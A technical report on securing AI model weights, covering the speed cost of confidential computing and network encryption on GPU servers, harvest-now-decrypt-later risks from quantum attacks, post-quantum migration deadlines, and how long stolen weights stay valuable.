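Encrypting files, network connections and the traffic inside a server takes time. On one server with suitable software, a model running in confidential mode loses a few percent of its speed, far less than it would lose by computing on weights that stay encrypted. With unsuitable software, it can lose more than a third. The main studies tested no more than a single server with eight accelerators, so the slowdown across a large cluster is still mostly unknown.

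### Encrypting ordinary network traffic

Servers normally download weights and request keys over **TLS**, the protocol that secures websites. TLS encrypts the data sent between two programs, and the CPU usually does the encryption. If the checkpoint program has already encrypted the file, TLS encrypts it a second time.

Three other protocols work at a lower level, so they can protect traffic without changes to the programs that send it. Network cards can do the encryption instead of the CPU.

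- **IPsec** encrypts packets between two machines or two sites. The routers in between can forward the packets without decrypting them.
- **MACsec** encrypts each Ethernet link separately. Every switch on the path decrypts the data, so the operator has to trust every switch, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains.
- **PSP**, which Google developed, gives each connection its own key. Google found that IPsec could not do this, and that IPsec hardware supported only a small number of tunnels between sites.

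Google Cloud uses TLS for connections with users and PSP within and between its data centers. It uses IPsec between sites where it has to work with other companies' equipment.

### Encrypting direct transfers between servers

AI clusters move much of their data by *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory, including GPU memory, with little work for either CPU. Encrypting this traffic on the CPU would bring back the CPU work that RDMA avoids, so the network hardware has to encrypt it instead.

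The encryption options depend on the network. RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet, can use IPsec or MACsec. Rambus' *The Evolving Landscape of AI/HPC Connectivity* recommends IPsec for RoCE and MACsec for links between data centers. A presentation at the Netdev conference instead describes a network processor that encrypts RoCE with MACsec. Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard, has its own encryption layer, which borrows from IPsec and PSP. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* notes that this layer is incompatible with the older protocols.

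InfiniBand, the main alternative to Ethernet in these clusters, has several "keys" that, according to NVIDIA, control which devices can communicate, change settings or write to memory. These keys do not encrypt anything. A partition key, for example, is a 16-bit label in each packet, and switches drop packets with the wrong label.

Oracle uses partition keys to separate customers on its InfiniBand clusters. It also checks the location of every network card against its records, and every day it changes the keys that protect the network's settings. These measures keep one customer's server from reaching another's data, but they would not stop someone who tapped a cable from reading it. Oracle's account does not describe any encryption of the data.

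RDP, a company that sells GPU systems, says that InfiniBand and RoCE networks generally run without encryption because encrypting at their speeds used to be impractical. One vendor's remark is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it is consistent with Oracle's description.

AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists server types whose network hardware encrypts data sent between them, including recent NVIDIA servers and ones with Amazon's Trainium chips. It says the encryption covers EFA, Amazon's RDMA network, and does not affect performance. The servers must be in the same region and on the same or directly connected private networks, and the traffic must not pass through a load balancer or similar service. Since AWS runs the hardware, the encryption protects against a tapped cable but not against AWS.

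Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* describes encryption within Google's networks, but excludes both NVLink, which connects NVIDIA GPUs, and the links between Google's own accelerators (TPUs).

| Link | Does it normally encrypt the weights? |
|---|---|
| Object storage to server | Yes, with TLS |
| Between data centers | Yes at AWS and Google; developers with their own fiber have to arrange it |
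| Between servers, using RDMA | Yes on the listed AWS servers; often not on InfiniBand or RoCE |
| Between NVIDIA GPUs | Only in confidential mode, on Blackwell or later |
| Between Google TPUs | Not covered by Google's general promise |
| Between CPU and GPU | Only in confidential mode |

### Loading the 2 TB model

Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a recent Intel server processor can process at most about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM. On one core, decrypting the file would take:

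2,000 GB ÷ 13.9 GB per second = 144 seconds

The work would take about 2.3 seconds if it were split perfectly across 64 cores, 32 in each of two servers. This is a best case, because each server would have to read and write about 445 GB of memory per second.

In confidential mode, the CPU then has to encrypt the weights again to send them to the GPUs. Each of the 16 GPUs receives 125 GB. At about 10 GB per second, this takes 12.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds at the unencrypted rate of 51.6 GB per second. More CPU threads don't help, because NVIDIA's software encrypts the data for each GPU on only one core at a time.

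Other measurements of this copying speed vary widely. Asad and Grunseid give a much lower figure elsewhere in their paper. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300 GPUs, a later Blackwell model. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, tested an H100.

| Measurement | Speed per GPU | Time for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
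| Asad and Grunseid, unencrypted | 51.6 GB/s | 2.4 s |
| Asad and Grunseid, main transfer test | About 10 GB/s | 12.5 s |
| Asad and Grunseid, other figure | 3.5 GB/s | 36 s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | 4–11 GB/s | 11–31 s |
| Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | 15.0 GB/s | 8.3 s |
| Tan and colleagues | 5.8 GB/s | 21 s |

*Pinned* memory stays at a fixed physical location so that a GPU can fetch data from it directly. It is normally faster than ordinary memory, but it was slower in Verma and Drean's tests with confidential computing. A loading program written for conventional servers may therefore need changing.

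Downloading the weights usually takes longer than decrypting them or copying them to the GPUs. Over a network connection of 100 gigabits per second, each server needs 80 seconds to fetch its 1 TB. One core can decrypt the data as fast as it arrives, and eight GPUs can receive 10 GB per second each, which is more than six times the download speed in total. If the program decrypts and copies each chunk on arrival, encryption should add almost no time.

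If the program finishes each stage before starting the next, encryption adds about 12 seconds. In the LMSYS test of weight caching, loading a trillion-parameter model took about 495 seconds without encryption, so 12 more seconds would have increased the loading time by less than 3 percent. However, the 12 seconds is a calculated figure, and a confidential virtual machine may also receive network data more slowly than an ordinary one.

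### What the Blackwell study measured

Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 study is the most detailed on current hardware. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same eight-GPU B200 server, using the same disks and model files. Inference results here are losses in output per second, and training results are increases in the time per training step.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
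|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model and software | 8 | About 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format | 8 | 13% |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some weights per token | 8 | 11% |
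| Training the 41-billion-parameter model in 8-bit format | 8 | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid summarize the loss of speed as about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, 30 to 40 percent for poor configurations, and 10 to 13 percent for training. They leave the 8-bit result out of their training summary.

The low inference figures for MiniMax come from 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14 percent. Reading a prompt sends a lot of data between GPUs at once, and this step takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

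Single runs were also noisy. The same eight-GPU setting showed a loss of 4.8 percent in one series and 1.1 percent in another. Asad and Grunseid therefore ran their main comparison five times in each mode on two occasions, and measured losses of 2.8 and 3.6 percent.

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Their method of paired tests is sound, and they publish the bad results as well as the good, but they chose which workload to put in the headline. They did not measure transfers between servers, attestation or the startup of the confidential virtual machine.

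### Costlier commands to the GPU

The CPU sends the GPU a command for each small piece of work. In confidential mode the command travels over an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds on one GPU. With all eight GPUs in confidential mode, each command took about 31 microseconds.

To generate one token for each of eight requests, vLLM sent about 185 commands:

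185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

That matches the measured slowdown from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. The encryption itself took only 0.5 percent of the processor's time, so a faster cipher would barely help.

The main remedy is to use a *CUDA graph*, a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU can replay after a single command from the CPU. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph but only 4 percent longer with one.

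Standard software can also leave the GPU waiting for the CPU. After each step, the CPU copies the new token back from the GPU, normally in the background while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, and in the Qwen3-8B test, GPU utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of this loss.

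### Traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs share each layer of a model, they have to combine their partial results before moving to the next layer. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent. A small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces this traffic. MiniMax on four GPUs produced 94 percent as much output as on eight, with about half the percentage loss from encryption. Giving each GPU different requests and different parts of the model also reduces the traffic, because the GPUs don't have to combine results for every attention step. For a 397-billion-parameter model arranged this way, the loss was 11 percent with 4,000-token prompts and 2 percent with 32,000-token prompts.

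Encryption on the links between GPUs probably explains only part of the slowdown from using several GPUs, although Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to it. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which does not encrypt those links. They suspect that setup work in the GPU's firmware causes the delay. A developer would therefore gain little speed by leaving the links unencrypted.

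Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off *multicast*, a feature that lets the switch between GPUs add up partial results. The switch is outside the protected area and cannot read the data, so the GPUs must add the results themselves.

### Why other studies found different costs

Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, yet they report much larger slowdowns. When they ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 118 percent for a single request and by 49 percent for 32 requests with long prompts. The increase was about 1 percent in some tests with software that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Most of their inference figures come from one run per setting, but the pattern agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results for unpatched software.

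Their training results are harder to reconcile. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model reduced throughput by 18 percent on eight H200s and 21 percent on eight B300s. *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights instead, lost 30 to 32 percent because it does less computation, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. The H200s are Hopper GPUs and their links were unencrypted, so link encryption cannot explain the 18 percent loss. A developer planning a training run should allow for a loss of more than 10 to 13 percent until it has tested its own software.

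NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98 percent of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with a still-low average of 3.9 percent. Only two of the 14 settings lost 2 percent or less. NVIDIA used patched software for these tests.

The September 2025 study by Chrapek and colleagues found throughput losses of 4 to 8 percent on a single H100 running a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests or longer prompts. They also ran models on Intel CPUs without a GPU. TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10 percent on one processor, but Intel's TDX reduced it by 12 to 24 percent when the model used two, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange. The H100 test used only one GPU, so it doesn't measure the slowdown from encrypting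 data sent between GPUs.

Features that speed up ordinary inference can also increase the overhead of encryption. *Speculative decoding* guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller effect in their own system, where the maximum loss rose from 7 percent to 10.7 percent.

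### PipeLLM: encrypting before the GPU asks

Some servers run models that don't fit in GPU memory and copy weights from host memory as needed. Confidential mode makes this much slower. When Tan and colleagues ran a model that needed 132 GB on an H100 with 80 GB, confidential mode reduced throughput by as much as 88.2 percent.

The PipeLLM system predicts which weights the GPU will need next and encrypts them while the GPU is still computing. Models use their layers in a fixed order, so the prediction is usually easy. But each transfer's number serves as its nonce, so the GPU cannot decrypt a block that PipeLLM encrypted as transfer 3 if it arrives as transfer 2. To correct a mismatch, PipeLLM can reorder the blocks or send a one-byte dummy transfer to advance the count.

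This cut the loss to less than 19.6 percent. Most of the remaining loss came from a copying limit of about 40 GB per second, which applied even when the encryption was done in advance. The dummy transfers might also reveal when the server is moving weights, and Tan and colleagues leave the security consequences to further research.

Large clusters avoid this kind of swapping by using enough GPUs to hold the whole model. The technique might still help with loading, where the order of the weights is known in advance. At 40 GB per second, each GPU in the 2 TB example would receive its share in 3.1 seconds instead of 12.5.

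### Repeated transfers in reinforcement learning

Loading speed matters much more in reinforcement learning because inference workers need new weights repeatedly throughout the run. The workers generate answers, the training cluster uses scores for those answers to update the weights, and the workers then load the new weights.

Suppose a pair of eight-GPU servers receives a new 2 TB copy every ten minutes and stops work while it loads. The network could then cost far more than the decryption. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidential GPU machines, which could not use RDMA, exchanged data at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary machines. They discuss machines with one GPU each, so an eight-GPU server might manage 3 GB per second for each GPU or only 3 GB per second in total:

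| Network speed | Time to receive the weights | Share of each ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 GB/s per server, without confidential mode | 25 s | 4% |
| 3 GB/s per GPU, in confidential mode | 42 s | 7% |
| 3 GB/s per server, in confidential mode | 333 s | 56% |

Chrapek and colleagues also cite an overhead of up to 90 percent for IPsec. AWS claims that encryption in its network hardware causes no loss of speed, so the choice of equipment probably matters more than the choice of protocol.

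To reduce the delay, the training program can encrypt each update once, under a new data key, and send the same encrypted chunks to every worker. The network then doesn't need to encrypt them again, and each server makes only one key request per update. The workers can also run a 4-bit version of the model, which shrinks the update from 2 TB to about 0.6 TB.

Workers can also receive an update in host memory while they keep using the old weights. They then stop only for the copy to the GPUs, which takes 12.5 seconds, or 2 percent of each ten minutes. Each server needs about 1 TB of spare host memory for this, and some answers come from slightly outdated weights.

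### The missing measurement across servers

None of these studies measured repeated weight updates or training across several confidential servers. The single-server results are a poor guide to either, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory. A training step also can't finish until the slowest machine does, so a delay that affects any given server only occasionally could slow a thousand-server run at almost every step.

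A useful test would run the same workloads on 2, 4 and 16 servers, with confidential mode and network encryption each switched on and off. It should measure how long a server takes to start, complete attestation and give its first answer; how long each training step takes; and how long it takes to deliver new weights to every worker. The testers should also record network traffic to confirm that the encryption was on.

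The test should include newer hardware too. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that confidential computing on its Rubin chips performs comparably to unencrypted operation. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine over a hardware-encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make direct transfers between servers possible again, once the GPU, the network card and the rest of the server support it. Tan and colleagues question whether the encryption hardware in a server's CPUs could keep up with eight GPUs at once.

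## Whether stolen encrypted weights can be read later

An attacker who cannot read encrypted weights today can keep a copy and hope to get the key or break the encryption later. Security engineers call this *harvest now, decrypt later*. A 2 TB model fits on one ordinary hard drive, so storing it costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot re-encrypt a copy that a thief already has. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The warning concerned secrets in general and did not mention weights.

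The stolen copy stays unreadable only as long as the cipher holds and nobody gets a key that leads to it.

### A wrapping key stolen years later

The simplest way to read an old encrypted copy is to get its key later, which doesn't require a quantum computer. Suppose a thief copies an encrypted checkpoint from a backup in 2026, along with the wrapped data key stored beside it. In 2029, the thief bribes an administrator or finds a forgotten backup of the wrapping key. The thief can then unwrap the data key and read the checkpoint.

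Routine key rotation in 2027 would not have prevented this, because the thief still has the old wrapped copy of the data key. The developer also has to move all the data keys it still needs to the new wrapping key, then destroy the old one in every HSM and backup. On AWS, this means creating a separate key and deleting the old one instead of relying on automatic rotation.

Destroying the wrapping key doesn't help if the thief can get the data key another way, for example by decrypting a recording of the connection that carried it.

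### What a quantum computer would break

RSA, one of the main public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a much larger one. *Shor's algorithm*, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer find them quickly. A toy example with the number 21 shows how:

1. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six numbers again.
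2. Halve the length of the pattern, which gives 3, and calculate 2³ = 8.
3. Take the numbers on either side of 8. The largest factor that 7 shares with 21 is 7, and the largest that 9 shares with 21 is 3. So 21 = 3 × 7.

For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to measure, but a quantum computer could find its length, and the remaining steps are easy. A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which most TLS connections have used to agree on a key.

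AES has no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on it is *Grover's algorithm*, which searches 2²⁵⁶ possible keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps. A quantum computer that ran a billion of these steps a second, far faster than any machine anyone expects to build, would take about 10²² years. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search, since a million of them would make the search only a thousand times faster. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need nearly 600 years, and a million machines about seven months. This is a good reason to use the 256-bit keys that RAND asks for from SL2 upward.

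The weight files are therefore much safer than the connections that carry their keys:

| What the attacker records | Usual protection | Could a quantum computer expose it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weight file | AES-256 | No known practical way |
| Data key wrapped by a KMS | AES-256 | No known practical way |
| Data key sent over TLS | Elliptic-curve key exchange | Yes |
| Data key encrypted for a TEE's public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Yes |
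| Attestation | Elliptic-curve signature | It contains no secret, but an attacker could forge new ones |

Signatures are less urgent than key exchange because a key service checks each attestation when it arrives, so a forgery made in 2035 cannot change a decision made in 2026. Once the signature scheme can be broken, however, an attacker could calculate a chip's signing key from the public key in its certificate, without the physical access that the memory-slot attacks require.

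### Decrypting one recorded load

Suppose a server in a rented data center loads the 2 TB model while an attacker taps the line to the developer's key service.

1. The server and the key service each pick a private number and send the other a public value calculated from it. Each combines its own private number with the other's public value, and both get the same secret, from which they make a session key.
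2. The key service sends the 32-byte data key, encrypted with the session key. The attacker records the whole exchange, which takes up a few kilobytes.
3. The attacker separately copies the encrypted model from a poorly protected backup.
4. Years later, the attacker uses a quantum computer to work out the server's private number from its public value, then calculates the session key and decrypts the data key.
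5. The attacker uses the data key to decrypt the model in the ordinary way.

The attacker does not have to break AES. Both sides erased their private numbers after the connection, a standard precaution called *forward secrecy*, but this protects only against someone who later steals a long-term key. Shor's algorithm can recover the erased numbers from the public values alone. If the key service had also encrypted the data key with a TEE's public key, the attacker would need to run the algorithm a second time.

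If 1,000 servers all request the same data key, the attacker needs a recording of only one request, so upgrading 999 of them still leaves the model exposed. Using two encryptors from different suppliers, as the SL5 standard requires between sites, would not help either if both set up their keys with elliptic curves.

### The replacement algorithms

NIST published standards for two of the main replacements in 2024. **ML-KEM** lets two machines agree on a secret key, and **ML-DSA** makes digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small random errors, much like the toy homomorphic encryption of weights. This example sends a single bit, with numbers wrapping around at 1,000:

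1. The server picks a secret, 7, and a public number, 123. It calculates 123 × 7, adds an error of 1, and publishes the result, 862.
2. The key service picks a temporary secret, 4. It sends 123 × 4 plus an error of 2, which is 494.
3. To send a 1, which it represents as 500, it also calculates 862 × 4 + 500 with an error of −1. That is 3,947, which wraps around to 947.
4. The server calculates 947 − 7 × 494 = −2,511, which wraps around to 489. Since 489 is much closer to 500 than to 0, the bit is a 1.

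Anyone could guess a secret as small as 7. ML-KEM uses secrets made of 512 to 1,024 numbers and sends 256 bits at once.

The overhead is negligible for a model load. With ML-KEM-768, the middle of the three versions, the two sides exchange 2,272 bytes instead of the 64 bytes of a common elliptic-curve exchange. ML-DSA signatures are a few kilobytes instead of about 64 bytes, which could matter more for a small security chip.

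Many systems use a *hybrid* exchange, which runs ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method together and derives the session key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in ML-KEM while elliptic curves remain secure, but once a quantum computer can break them, ML-KEM is the only protection left.

Because a developer knows in advance which machines will load its models, it can also install a random 256-bit key on each server and on the key service, and mix that key into every TLS connection between them. An attacker who recorded a connection would need the key to decrypt the traffic, even after breaking the public-key exchange. The developer would have to deliver these keys safely and replace them regularly, so this suits a few hundred servers better than a rapidly changing fleet.

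### Support in key services and hardware

Key exchange is the furthest along in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that engineers prioritized it because attackers can record connections now to decrypt later. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and so does SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. Ryan has seen much less use of ML-DSA, though some systems sign software and certificates with it.

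AWS's key service has accepted hybrid ML-KEM connections and offered ML-DSA signing keys since 2025. Google Cloud added previews of both algorithms to its key service that year. Even when the service supports ML-KEM, an older program on the developer's server may still connect using only elliptic curves, so the developer should inspect its own traffic to see which key exchange each server uses.

HSM makers including Thales and Entrust released firmware with both algorithms in 2025. New firmware can need a new FIPS validation, which is slow. In June 2026, the White House ordered NIST to speed up the process in the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*.

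Attestation is harder to upgrade. Intel's and AMD's current server processors and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs sign attestations with elliptic-curve keys, some of which are fixed in the chip. A developer can protect the exchange with ML-KEM to keep the data key secret, but anyone who could break elliptic-curve cryptography could still forge the attestation evidence inside it. A complete upgrade would require replacing the signatures at every step from the manufacturer's certificate to the individual chip.

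### When an attack might be possible

In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take eight hours and 20 million noisy (error-prone) qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026, Iceberg Quantum, a start-up, estimated fewer than 100,000. Its method of correcting errors needs fewer qubits but requires connections between distant ones. The next month, Google researchers estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take minutes with fewer than 500,000 qubits.

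The estimate for RSA has fallen about 200-fold in seven years through better algorithms and error correction alone. But these calculations are for machines that nobody has built. The largest general-purpose quantum computers of 2025 had roughly a thousand qubits, and adding more while keeping errors low is difficult. The US government wants a "scientifically relevant" quantum computer by 2028, according to PYMNTS's *White House Looks to Speed Up Transition to Quantum Computing* (2026), but a machine could be useful to scientists long before it could break RSA.

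Even a machine that took a week to break each key could seriously threaten weights. It could break only about 50 keys a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully, and one recorded key request for a leading model would be an obvious choice.

### Weaknesses found by AI

An attack might also come from better mathematics, which AI models have begun to find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that researchers found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. The model did that work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

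The other result sped up an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling. The full cipher has ten rounds, and AES-256 has 14, so the result does not expose encrypted weights. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

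In November, Anthropic announced a quantum attack on the family of mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), made up of outside cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that breaking the actual standards this way would take far more computation than earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The new method gains its advantage as each component of the problem gets larger, but stronger versions of ML-KEM use more components of the same size.

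The group expects others to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether those improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing to adopt them, at the highest security level each application can support, because RSA and elliptic curves would be far easier for a quantum computer to break. Ryan likewise advises people already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce a worse mistake.

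On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat, that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods.

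The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Tsai records that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The official advice to move to post-quantum standards is consistent with this, because those standards replace public-key methods and would not fix a flaw in AES. But the companies have not confirmed it, and they have not said how much easier the weaknesses make an attack or whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

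If it doesn't, an attacker might be able to decrypt recorded key requests before anyone builds a large quantum computer. Outsiders cannot estimate how soon that could happen, so a developer who plans only around the quantum estimates could be too optimistic.

### Deadlines for changing over

The NSA (2022) announced its post-quantum requirements for national security systems four years ago. On December 2, 2026, it urged the operators and suppliers of those systems to move faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the first purchasing deadline was 30 days away. These are the main dates:

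| Date | Who | What should be in place |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Suppliers of new US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own plans | Migration of their systems, with critical ones finishing earlier |
| 2029 | Google, by its own target | Migration of its systems |
| December 31, 2030 | US agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum key exchange |
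| December 31, 2030 | Certain federal contractors, under a planned rule | NIST's standards, including post-quantum ones |
| December 31, 2031 | US agencies, for the same systems | Post-quantum signatures |

The agencies' 2030 and 2031 deadlines cover designated high-value assets and systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. The June order gave regulators until December 19, 2026, to propose the rule for contractors. None of these deadlines directly requires a private developer to protect its own weights, but a developer that sells to the government may have to meet some of them.

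### How long stolen weights stay valuable

One view is that model weights lose their value too quickly for delayed decryption to matter much. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a comparable model would cost about 370,000 times less to run:

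13⁵ = 371,293

A thief who decrypted a 2026 model in 2031 would have a model that cost much more to run than a newer one of similar ability. The thief would also have missed the period when the model gave its developer an advantage. For a laboratory automating its own research, the setting the SL5 standard was written for, most of that advantage could be gone within a few months.

But weights are also sensitive for reasons that a benchmark score doesn't measure. A stolen model that could help build a weapon might stay dangerous after it stopped being competitive. The old weights would add little danger if anyone could by then download an equally capable model without safeguards, but they could add a lot if developers had kept such models restricted.

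Private training data can stay sensitive for longer. Models memorize some of the text they learn from, and a medical record or the name of an intelligence source may need protection for decades, however cheap models become. An old model could also help an attacker find weaknesses in its successors if the developer trained them in similar ways.

For most general-purpose models, secrecy probably matters commercially for two or three years. A model trained on classified or personal records needs protection for as long as the records do. A developer may find it easier to keep such data out of training than to guarantee that the encryption will hold for 30 years.

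### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organization is moving fast enough. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years it will take to change the encryption, and *Z* the years until an attack is possible. The data is at risk if:

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

The two times add up because an attacker can record a vulnerable connection on the last day before the change, and that recording must stay secret for another *X* years. Starting from the end of 2026, with invented but plausible values:

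| Model | *X* | *Y* | An attack is harmless only if it comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, rapid change | 2 | 0.5 | Mid-2029 |
| Commercial model, change by the end of 2030 | 2 | 4 | End of 2032 |
| Model with long-lasting secrets, rapid change | 10 | 0.5 | Mid-2037 |
| Model with long-lasting secrets, change by the end of 2030 | 10 | 4 | End of 2040 |

For the commercial model, a rapid change removes most of the danger unless an attack arrives within about two and a half years. For the model with lasting secrets, even a rapid change leaves more than ten years in which an attack would do harm. The developer can shorten *Y* but has little control over *X* or *Z*. It is too late to protect connections that someone has already recorded.

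The test also shows why uncertainty about *Z* is a poor reason to delay hybrid key exchange. The exchange adds a few kilobytes to each model load, so it is worth adopting even for weights that will matter for only two years. Replacing every accelerator to get post-quantum attestation would be far more expensive, and old attestations contain no secrets, so most developers can reasonably wait until they next buy hardware.

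### Being able to replace algorithms quickly

The events of 2026 raised doubts about both old and new public-key methods within days of each other. A developer cannot be sure which algorithms will last, so it should be able to replace any of them without rebuilding its systems, an ability called *crypto-agility*. The NSA advises organizations to start with an inventory of where they use cryptography, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

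For weights, the inventory should cover every connection that carries a data key, the tools that import and back up keys, software signatures, and the certificates used for attestation. Each encrypted file and wrapped key should have a label naming its algorithm, and the authentication tag should cover that label. The loader also needs a list of the algorithms it still accepts. Otherwise, an attacker could make it fall back on a broken one, which is the main way that supporting several algorithms can weaken a system.

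Replacing the cipher on stored weights would take more work than replacing a key exchange. The 14,400 checkpoints in the earlier example total 202 petabytes. At 13.9 GB per second per core, 1,000 cores could encrypt them in about four hours, but reading and writing the data would probably take much longer. Keeping fewer old checkpoints would reduce this work and leave less for a thief to steal.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI's new skill at breaking codes has come at a good time, because organizations are already replacing their public-key algorithms and can still reject weak candidates. That is less true of hardware, because the accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues want by 2028 or 2029 would have identity keys set at manufacture and might stay in use for years. Chipmakers should therefore give them a post-quantum signature method from the start, and preferably a second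 method based on different mathematics, since no software update can add a new key to a chip that has no protected place to store it.
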